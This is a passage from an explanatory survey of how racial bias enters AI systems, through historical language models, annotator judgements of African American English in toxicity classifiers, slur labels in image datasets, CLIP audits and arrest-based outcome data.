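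This is a correlation across sentences, and direct changes to the training text gave less consistent results. The study also compared 25 models whose developers had varied only the mix of training text. Leaving out text from Reddit, a discussion site, raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. Adding more of one collection of web text changed scores with no steady trend. Co-occurrence helps to explain which sentences a given model favours, but it does not yet predict how a new mix of text will affect the scores, so the gap in theory that Biderman and colleagues described remains.

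Later training left most of this in place. Yahia and colleagues scrambled a model's internal numbers for a word such as "Italy", which weakened its bias towards the stereotype. They then restored the original numbers in one layer at a time to see where the bias returned. Numbers copied from the model before later training restored the bias about as well as the later model's own numbers did. Racial bias was slightly weaker after later training in all three model families they compared. All the models had at most 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the largest current systems have.

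### Where stereotypes can be read and where they take effect

An association inside a model does not necessarily affect its answers. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, measured associations and answers separately in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using short stories with questions in four languages. In one story, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab by phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. In Dutch, one model still answered "grandfather" when asked who was uncomfortable with the phone.

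To find where the information is readable, the researchers trained a probe at each layer. A probe is a small classifier like the one for crime stories, but it weights the model's internal numbers instead of words. Each probe had to distinguish texts that ended in the correct answer from texts that ended in the stereotyped one. Probes did best in the middle layers, scoring 0.85 to 0.90, where guessing would score about 0.5. To find where the information affects the answer, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if a layer's numbers came from a different version of the story. The effect was largest at the final layer in all three models, 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth beyond the layer where the probe did best.

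I find the second peak less informative than the gap suggests, since the answer is computed directly from the final layer.

A probe might succeed by detecting a conflict with the facts of the story instead of a stereotype, because the stereotyped answer was always wrong in the stories the probes were trained on.

The stories behind this evidence covered age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not race. When the researchers switched off individual internal features that seemed linked to stereotypes, some removals reduced measured bias and others increased it, and no feature had a consistent effect across all the categories. Findings about age or gender are therefore a poor guide to where a model holds its associations about race.

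### Models trained only on old text

Most language models learn from text of many periods at once, which makes it hard to trace a stereotype to its source. This is easier with a model trained only on text from before a certain date, because nothing it writes about a group can come from later writing. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present one such model, TypewriterLM, and describe others, including Ranke-4B, which a team of economic historians made. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used Talkie-1930, one of the largest. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained a set of Polish models.

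| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | English, 98 per cent of it books from Harvard's libraries | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Historical text, in several versions | 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Up to 349 million | Polish, mostly periodicals | 1918 |

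Talkie also has a twin trained on modern web text, but the twin is an imperfect control because web pages differ from old books and court judgments in more than their date. A difference between the twins could come from the kind of writing, the period, or both. Yakura and colleagues make the general point that every available model differs from a historical one in more than its cutoff date.

Historical models can contain information from after their cutoff dates. Talkie could name the US president of 1936. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had some information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced it to a library catalogue that dated long-running journals by their first issue. They found such leaks for under 1 per cent of the later events they asked about. Modern social values would be harder to detect than modern facts. Such values can also enter when developers use a present-day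 AI model to teach a historical one to hold a conversation. To limit this, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the old source passages.

Wieszcz-XIX appears to be the only one of the four models with published counts of what it writes about ethnic groups. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM's general abilities and its knowledge of events, and warn only that it may produce offensive content. Yakura and colleagues measured Talkie's effect on its users by randomly assigning 240 people to Talkie or a present-day model. Compared with the other group, Talkie users came to believe less strongly that people in the past were more moral. Anyone can ask such a model about race and publish the replies, but replies to chosen questions don't show how often the model writes such things.

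Kocur has both kinds of evidence. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a middle-sized model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stock figure of the period. The largest model imitated a statistical report with invented numbers. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province, then wrote a few lines later that the province had once had 82,000 Jews in all. These prompts named the subject, so the results show that the models contain prejudice that a prompt about the subject can draw out.

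To estimate how often prejudiced continuations occur, Kocur used 2,577 neutral openings from documents that did not mention any national, ethnic or religious group. Of the largest model's continuations, 320 (12.4 per cent) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these, in random order, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. That is about 9 per cent of the continuations that mentioned a group, but with so few readings the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 24 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate implies roughly one prejudiced continuation for every 86 neutral openings.

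Judging prejudice in old text is unreliable. When five present-day language models applied Kocur's written criterion to nearly the same set of continuations, the share they labelled prejudiced ranged from 6 to 40 per cent.

The counts show that the model inherited prejudice from its sources, but not whether it reproduced or amplified that prejudice. Determining that would require the same count for the archive. The documents the openings came from can't replace that count, because Kocur chose them for not mentioning any group, and a model trained on the whole archive would be expected to mention groups more often than those documents did.

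### Whose writing the archive holds

A historical model learns from text that people published, libraries kept and someone later scanned, and each step leaves people out. Before the Civil War, several Southern US states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. American books from those years contain much more writing about Black people by white authors than by Black people themselves. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to such a model does not establish what the population of the time believed.

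Library collections narrow the record further. Nearly all of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's holdings, which favour American publications, and most of the rest is British. Trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, preserve ordinary people's speech, but they make up 0.07 per cent of the corpus and show those people mainly as defendants, victims and witnesses.

Almost four fifths of the text used to train Wieszcz-XIX comes from one digital library in Kraków. About 62 per cent of the scanned documents were published in Austria-Hungary and 23 per cent in the Russian Empire, though Polish was also spoken in Germany. The Polish National Library has the best collection of newspapers from the period, but its scanned text was behind a login when Kocur gathered the material in the summer of 2026, so it was not used to train the models. Scanning software also scrambles some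 pages beyond repair. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand and gave up on nine.

The choice of language also excludes people. Many of Galicia's Jews read and wrote in Yiddish, so a Polish-language archive includes Polish newspapers' descriptions of the Jewish tavern-keeper but not the Yiddish papers in which Jewish writers described their own communities.

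## How annotators' judgements of dialect enter text classifiers

Embeddings learn associations from unlabelled text. Websites use hate-speech and toxicity classifiers to find posts to hide or pass to a moderator. These classifiers also learn from labels, each of which records an annotator's opinion of a post. Hate speech attacks people for a characteristic such as race, while toxicity also covers comments that are merely rude.

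Annotators can misjudge a text when they don't know the writer's dialect. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed dialect that many Black Americans speak. "She at the library studying" is a complete sentence in AAE, and "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday".

### How the datasets are made

By one estimate, only 0.1 to 3 per cent of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse, so a random sample would give a classifier few examples to learn from. Researchers therefore usually search for posts that contain words from a list. In 2017 Thomas Davidson and others searched for tweets using about 1,000 terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. At least three paid online workers classified each tweet as "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither", and the majority's choice became the label. Of the 24,783 tweets, 77 per cent were labelled "offensive".

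Some of the listed terms are common in everyday AAE, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets. It returned far fewer AAE tweets about buses or the weather.

A majority vote removes mistakes only if annotators make them independently. If each of three annotators has a separate 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmless post, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three misread the same expressions in the same way, the majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time.

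Suppose that 10 per cent of posts in each dialect are truly offensive and the annotators catch all of them. After voting, they also flag 10 per cent of harmless AAE posts and 2 per cent of harmless non-AAE posts. Out of 1,000 AAE posts, 100 are offensive and another 90 are mislabelled as offensive, so the recorded rate is 19 per cent. Out of 1,000 non-AAE posts, 100 are offensive and only 18 are mislabelled, so the recorded rate is 11.8 per cent.

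A classifier that fits these labels perfectly reproduces the gap without amplifying it. It needs no explicit information about dialect, because AAE spellings and expressions act as proxies. The usual test would not reveal the problem, because the test posts carry labels from the same annotators. The classifier scores 100 per cent, although 90 of the 190 AAE posts it flags are harmless, compared with 18 of the 118 other posts it flags.

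### What two studies found in 2019

Two teams looked for this effect in real datasets. To identify dialect, both used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. The model used tweets with known locations and US census data to learn which words are typical of neighbourhoods with many Black or many white residents. It estimates how much of a new tweet's language is AAE and how much is "white-aligned".

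Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined the 2017 dataset and a larger one of about 100,000 tweets by Founta and others. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to label it "offensive" in the first dataset (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of those in AAE and 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. For the second classifier and the label "abusive", the figures were 26.0 and 4.5 per cent.

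These errors go beyond the invented example, since the classifiers flagged AAE tweets that the annotators had passed. The problem did not show in overall accuracy, as the first classifier correctly classified 94.3 per cent of AAE tweets and 87.5 per cent of white-aligned ones. Those figures imply that at most about one in eight AAE tweets in the test data lacked the "offensive" label, so wrongly flagging nearly half of them lowered accuracy only slightly. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) adds that a classifier might learn to link AAE with abuse even from perfect labels.

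Sap and colleagues' classifiers started from pretrained GloVe embeddings, so part of the gap could have come from associations in web text. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, avoided this by using only the words and short phrases in the tweets. They trained classifiers on five datasets: the two that Sap's team used, one by Golbeck and others, one by Waseem and Hovy, and one by Waseem alone. They then tested each classifier on tweets by people who mostly wrote in black-aligned or white-aligned language.

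| Dataset | Annotators | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Paid workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
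| Founta and others, 2018 | Paid workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

In 9 of 11 comparisons, classifiers applied the label to black-aligned tweets at a significantly higher rate. One comparison showed no difference. In the other, for racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, the rate was lower for black-aligned tweets, but the rates were very low. The gap also appeared when feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled the data.

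### Telling annotators the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment, because a correlation between dialect and labels doesn't show that annotators misjudged anything. They gave 1,351 tweets to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw its author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that AAE tweets could offend somebody in 42.5 per cent of their answers. The share fell to 33.1 per cent among workers shown the dialect and 30.1 per cent among those shown the race.

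The share of answers saying that the tweet offended the worker personally changed less. It fell from 26.9 to 18.0 per cent when workers saw the author's likely race. The fall was smaller when they saw only the dialect, and it was not statistically significant.

The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know, but it does not isolate knowledge of the dialect. The instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompts can reinforce annotators' biases instead of suppressing them.

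Hiring different annotators may not be enough. People who do not speak AAE are over-represented on Mechanical Turk, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), and about three quarters of Sap's workers were white. Yet in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators' race made no difference to how they rated AAE posts, but those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as more racist.

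### How much of the gap is dialect

Both 2019 studies inferred dialect from vocabulary, which risks circularity because the same word could lead one model to label a tweet AAE and another to label it offensive. Field and colleagues add that the tweet collection used to build the dialect model was never meant for inferring anyone's race.

Sap and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a second collection, 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race, so the comparison did not depend on the dialect model. The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0 per cent of being offensive, against 13.5 per cent for white authors. This ratio of 1.5 is smaller than the ratio of about 2 for inferred dialect, as expected, since many Black authors often write in standard English.

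Differences in vocabulary or topic could also produce a gap without any misjudgement. The n-word spelled with a final "a" appeared in 2.25 per cent of black-aligned tweets and 0.15 per cent of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7 and 0.5 per cent respectively. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets that contained one of these words. Most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 57.8 per cent of black-aligned and 64.5 per cent of white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

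Their published rates imply that these two words account for only about 2 points of the 10.8-percentage-point gap between the groups in "offensive" predictions. Sap and colleagues removed tweets containing each word in turn, and nearly all their correlations held. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta data, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the n-word spelled with an "a".

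That exception does not clearly count against the dialect explanation. Davidson and colleagues note that Black speakers typically use this form of the word innocuously, so if annotators read it as hateful, their misreading introduces the error into the data. A harder objection is that real rates of abuse might differ between the two groups of tweets. Sap and colleagues assumed they do not, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a difference without reliable labels for both race and abuse.

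Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on a few sentences that differed in dialect but not in meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95 per cent. The sentences were hand-picked, so the results show that the error occurs but not how often.

### When the name of a group raises the score

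A classifier can penalise a post for naming a group even if the annotators labelled every example correctly. In 2018 Dixon and others found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Words for identities were over-represented among the toxic comments in its training data, where "gay" often appeared as an insult. The word therefore gained weight, much as "Eastfield" did in the newspaper archive. Adding more harmless comments containing the word to the training data could correct this.

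Later classifiers have the same fault. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw during 2024. They found that the services frequently relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech and too often flagged replies that argue against hate. On one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385.

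### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) tested AAE, which Hartmann and colleagues had not, by running a widely used open classifier called toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard American English. The median for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced much of the difference. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless and inferred dialect with the same 2016 model, so the earlier objections still apply. Toxic-bert's documentation now recommends a successor.

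Platforms are replacing such classifiers with language models that apply a written policy to each post. The closest evidence on how these models treat Black users' speech concerns reclaimed slurs, words that a group has turned from an insult into a sign of solidarity. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2021 test in which four older systems judged only about 18 to 40 per cent of harmless reclaimed uses correctly, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They point out that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation.

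Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked six Black annotators whether they would want each of 100 posts containing the n-word reported if its author were Black, and if its author were not. In effect, Perspective scored every post as if its author were not Black. Its scores differed from the share of annotators who wanted a post reported by an average of 0.14 if the author was not Black, but 0.42 if the author was Black. It scored none of the posts below 0.40.

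Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four moderation systems on the same posts. They measured each system's agreement with the majority of annotators on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Nearly every system scored below 0 on the n-word, and the best scored 0.04. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs in the study, though its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

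The scores near zero are weaker evidence than they look, because the annotators barely agreed. Their agreement on whether a given post reclaimed the n-word was close to chance. The majority view of six people who disagree that much is unstable, so no system could match it reliably. The general models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind the newest ones.

None of this settles how a language model moderates ordinary AAE. The audits of commercial services and language models did not include sentences like "She at the library studying", which contains no slur and names no group. Evidence from related uses is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that models for scoring chatbot answers agreed with human preferences about 4 per cent less often on AAE texts. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two chatbots refused requests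 more often when told that the user was Black, but not when the request was written in AAE.

A written policy should be easier to correct than a set of old labels. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, which brought GPT-4o's and Gemma 2's decisions closer to the annotators' but made Llama 3's worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most when its policy stated that reclaimed language was allowed. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change also increased the risk of missing real abuse. WildGuard and Meta's LlamaGuard 3 could not be steered this way. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that language models often disagree markedly about the same post. Whether a Black user's post stays up can therefore depend on which model the platform uses.

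## Category lists and web captions in image recognition

The annotators who judged tweets chose from only a few labels, but image collections can have thousands. The makers of two widely used collections took their labels from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling by hand in 1985. WordNet groups nouns into sets of synonyms and, like any large dictionary, includes slurs and judgements of character. These became possible labels for photographs of people.

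### From dictionary entry to picture label

ImageNet, which drew nearly half its pictures from the United States, dates from 2009. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, some of whom helped create ImageNet, describe how it was built. For each noun, a program queried image search engines, and only about one in ten results was correct. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw the noun and its definition and clicked on every candidate picture that showed it. The finished collection had 14 million images in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of them for people.

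This procedure favours stereotypes even when the word is harmless. Search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so the category "Bahamian" filled with people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows something. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is a philanthropist, but a search for the word still returns pictures, and workers will approve some of them.

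A classifier can do well on a category that isn't visible in people, so high accuracy is not evidence that a category is visible. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 categories with inoffensive names. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on the categories that people found easy to picture and 53.0 per cent on the rest, while guessing would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. One of its best results was 89 per cent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because the pictures mostly showed ancient artefacts.

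### Slurs in the category lists

The other collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, contains pictures gathered automatically for more than 53,000 nouns copied from WordNet. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found racial slurs among its categories. Gizmodo reported that more than 1,750 pictures were labeled with the n-word.

The makers apologised and withdrew the collection permanently. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they explained that they could not reliably clean it by hand because it had too many pictures, each only 32 pixels square and often too small for a person to recognise. Prabhu and Birhane found that another collection built from the same dictionary, by the Chinese company Tencent, still had at least 315 of the categories that ImageNet's team had flagged, including "bad person".

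ImageNet's own list came to public attention in September 2019 through ImageNet Roulette, a website by the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford. Visitors uploaded a selfie, and the software returned the ImageNet category it rated the best match. The BBC reported that the results included racial slurs, "first offender" and "rape suspect", but also "newsreader". Paglen calls the project a provocation, and it is weak evidence about software in ordinary use because its makers deliberately trained it on the person categories. Most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A classifier limited to this subset cannot return a slur, but it can still make racially patterned mistakes, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found them.

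ImageNet's team had begun a review a year before the website drew attention, and blocked downloads of the full collection in January 2019. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories as offensive or sensitive. The flagged categories contained 600,040 images. Online raters found only 158 of the other 1,239 categories easy to picture, and Yang and colleagues advised researchers to train on those alone. In March 2021 ImageNet announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full collection, leaving 130.

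Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan in a statement to The Art Newspaper (2019), but questioned how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper issues. Yang and colleagues conceded part of this point, writing that calling a category safe means only that "the label itself is not deemed offensive", though it may still be impossible or wrong to infer that label from someone's appearance.

### How CLIP learns from captions

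CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and the English text that accompanied them online, so it has no category list from which a team could delete entries. Open versions of CLIP rely largely on alt text, the description that a web page stores for people who cannot see an image, though website owners often write it to attract search engines instead.

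CLIP has two parts, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training takes a batch of picture-and-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every text. A batch of three pairs gives nine similarities, three for the true pairs and six for mismatches. Training adjusts the weights to raise the three and lower the six. Over many batches, the embeddings of pictures end up close to those of the kinds of text that accompany them.

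The caption serves as a label here, although its writer did not intend it as one. If web pages put words about crime beside photographs of Black men more often than beside photographs of white men, a model trained on those pages learns to associate those words more strongly with pictures of Black men. As with the Eastfield archive, this can happen even if every caption is accurate.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for this pattern in an open collection of 400 million image-caption pairs that researchers use to train their own versions of CLIP. They used AI models to find people in the pictures and label nearly 200 million of them by apparent gender and race. People who looked Black or Middle Eastern were linked with crime-related content more strongly than expected. The race labels are rough, but they agreed with human judgements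 about as well as two human judges agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Why "criminal" is not a neutral option

To classify a photograph with CLIP, the user writes a list of phrases, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP computes the cosine c between the photograph and each phrase and converts the cosines into probabilities:

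P(phrase j) = e^(100 × cⱼ) / sum of e^(100 × cₖ) over all the phrases k

Suppose the list has three phrases, and a man's portrait gets these invented cosines:

| Phrase | Cosine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a human being | 0.21 | 12% |
| A photo of a criminal | 0.23 | 88% |
| A photo of an animal | 0.15 | Under 0.1% |

The formula multiplies every cosine by 100 before comparing them, so a difference of 0.02 makes "criminal" about seven times as probable as "human being". The 88 per cent is a share among the phrases in the list and does not measure how likely the man is to have committed a crime. If the user deleted "human being" from the list, the share for "criminal" would rise to nearly 100 per cent, with the same photograph and model.

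A photograph does not show whether someone has a criminal record, but the model's probabilities for the listed phrases must still add up to 100 per cent, and the list has no phrase for "cannot tell". The model can separate "criminal" from the other phrases only by how closely the portrait resembles pictures that appeared beside similar words, which may depend on skin colour, expression or a plain background. Since no answer about criminality could be justified, an audit of this kind has no meaningful accuracy score, but it can compare how often the model ranks "criminal" highest for different groups.

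### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) used CLIP to classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. CLIP chose from 14 labels that combined a race with a gender, three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

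| Race in FairFace | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people far more often than to any other group. It gave crime-related labels most often to white people, which does not fit the stereotype of Black criminality.

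The other labels on the list may partly explain this. "Criminal" had to compete with the label for the person's own race and gender. Captions probably mention that someone is white less often than they mention that someone is Black, which would make the labels for white people weaker competitors. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this idea, but they did find that adding "child" to the list reduced the share of people aged 10 to 19 who received a crime-related or non-human label from 29.5 per cent to 14.7 per cent.

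### Missing faces and learned associations

The non-human labels resemble an error from 2015, when Google Photos labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as still unsolved in 2023.

Two faults could cause such an error. A model that has seen few dark-skinned faces may recognise them badly. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender, and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and under 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A model may also have learned to associate the group with the demeaning word from the text beside the pictures. As with the two hospital models that Suresh and Guttag imagined, more examples of the group should help with the first fault but not the second.

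Poor coverage of faces does not fully explain non-human labels. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training data, repeated OpenAI's test on models whose training pictures had blurred faces. These models had seen few clear faces of any race, but they gave non-human labels to at most 0.1 per cent of any group. The same models misclassified 20.7 per cent of Black men as women, so a low rate of one kind of error doesn't guarantee a low rate of the other.

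### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

Birhane and colleagues tested the effect of more training data by comparing models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion image-caption pairs. They tested the models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects gave consent, stated their own race and wore the same grey T-shirt. The researchers kept OpenAI's seven crime-related and non-human labels, dropped the labels for race and gender, and added "human being".

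The models almost never assigned an animal label, regardless of which collection they were trained on. The table gives the share of men each model labeled "criminal". The number at the end of each model's name is the width in pixels of the squares it divides a picture into.

| Model | Parameters | Training pairs | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 400 million | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
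| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 2 billion | 80% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 400 million | 89% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 2 billion | 49% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 400 million | 12% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 2 billion | 77% | 71% | 61% | 29% |

With more data, the largest model chose "criminal" much more often, but the two smaller ones chose it less often. An earlier study, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), had reported a fivefold rise for Black men.

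In ViT-B-32, the gap between the rates for Black and white men grew from 10 percentage points to 46, even though both rates fell. In ViT-L-14, the gap grew from 4 points to 16, but the ratio between the two rates shrank from 1.5 to 1.3. Researchers who claim that more data made a model more or less biased therefore need to specify whether they mean the rates, the gap or the ratio.

The rates for white men were also high. A portrait with a neutral expression and plain clothes looks rather like a police booking photograph, and that resemblance may have raised the rate for everyone. Birhane and colleagues did not test this possibility.

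The collections differed in filtering as well as size. The makers of both used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and text did not match well, but they lowered the required cosine similarity from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger one. The 2023 study also found that the share of captions a language classifier marked as hateful, targeted or aggressive was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger collection. That classifier may have faults like those of the systems that misjudged tweets in African American English.

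### Which data, and who selects them

Comparing two collections cannot establish a general rule about dataset size. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied 131 versions of CLIP trained on 26 datasets. They adapted the word association test, with its effect size d, to pictures and to mixtures of pictures and words. The choice of training dataset was the best predictor of a model's scores. The number of image-text pairs and parameters had no significant effect, which fits the mixed results from the Chicago portraits.

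The lowest scores came from models trained on collections such as CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names in the captions with the word "person". Compared with that baseline, d was 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data and 0.61 higher for models trained on data that another neural network had selected for quality. Ghate and colleagues conclude that selecting data for performance can amplify bias.

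That conclusion is less certain for race than it sounds. The estimates pool tests on race, gender and age with tests on flowers and insects, and a more capable model may simply reflect people's preference for flowers over insects more strongly. When the researchers compared photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the setting closest to the "criminal" test, the average result for race went against the usual stereotype.

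*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that selection changes who appears in the data. It examined the use of CLIP to filter 12.8 billion image-text pairs down to the 30 per cent whose picture and text matched best. The filter was more likely to discard material about LGBTQ+ people, older women and non-Western countries, and some of these groups were already scarce in the data. Material from stock-photo sites and US and British news sites passed at much higher rates than average. Yang and colleagues had singled out stock photography as a source of stereotyped pictures. An association in one CLIP model can therefore influence which pictures later models learn from.

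### Artificial prompts and current models

These audits offer models categories such as "criminal" that people would not use to sort their own photographs, so it is unclear what the results reveal about real use. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), which audits multilingual versions of CLIP, defends fixed phrases as a way to expose associations without needing correct answers. The percentages also depend on wording. Birhane and colleagues admit that a synonym for "human being" or a different sentence template could reverse their results, but say they used the standard settings throughout.

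The objection is strongest against the percentages, because they depend on the list of phrases as much as on the model. It is weaker against the claim that the associations exist and can matter, since other systems use the same embeddings. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of a robot controlled partly by CLIP, which showed racial and gender bias when it acted on words such as "criminal" and "doctor". The filter that Hong and colleagues studied also relied on CLIP's cosine similarities, although OpenAI had ruled out any deployed use of the model in its documentation. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) report in *Physiognomy Revisited* that image generators can also carry associations with crime.

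Newer vision-language models answer questions about pictures in sentences, so they can decline to judge. *FairLens* (2026) describes a test of whether they do, in which researchers show eight models only a face and check the answers for unsupported inferences about threat, trustworthiness or health.

*Melange* (2026) tested 23 models on seven kinds of bias. On its fairness measure, the models consistently scored highest for race and religion and tended to score lowest for age and appearance. Their non-neutral answers overwhelmingly followed human stereotypes. Larger models were fairer in the Qwen2.5-VL family, but the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 had the widest gap between text and image results in the study. Neither family is among the strongest systems of late 2026. Within each family, the ranking of the seven biases hardly changed with model size. *Melange* attributes this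 to the part that processes images and to later training, but a stable ranking alone cannot distinguish those causes from the data.

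## When a recorded outcome stands in for the real one

Many classifiers predict events, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a patient will need extra care. Often the available data record only an institution's response to the event, such as an arrest, a hospital bill or a hiring decision. Designers train on this recorded outcome because they have no closer measure of the event. A model that predicts it well has learned both how people behave and how the institution treats them, and its score does not separate the two.

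### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group commit an offence in a given year. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol A's neighbourhoods more. If they never arrest an innocent person, they record 100 arrests in group A and 50 in group B.

A model that fits these files perfectly gives members of group A an average risk of 10 per cent and members of group B 5 per cent. It rates A as twice as risky, although both groups offend at the same 20 per cent rate, because an arrest rate is the product of two others:

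P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest, given an offence)

For group A the true factors are 0.20 and 0.50, but 0.40 and 0.25 would also give 10 per cent. Arrest files alone cannot show which pair is correct. Ten million more records from the same police force would make the estimate of the product more precise but leave the two factors as uncertain as before.

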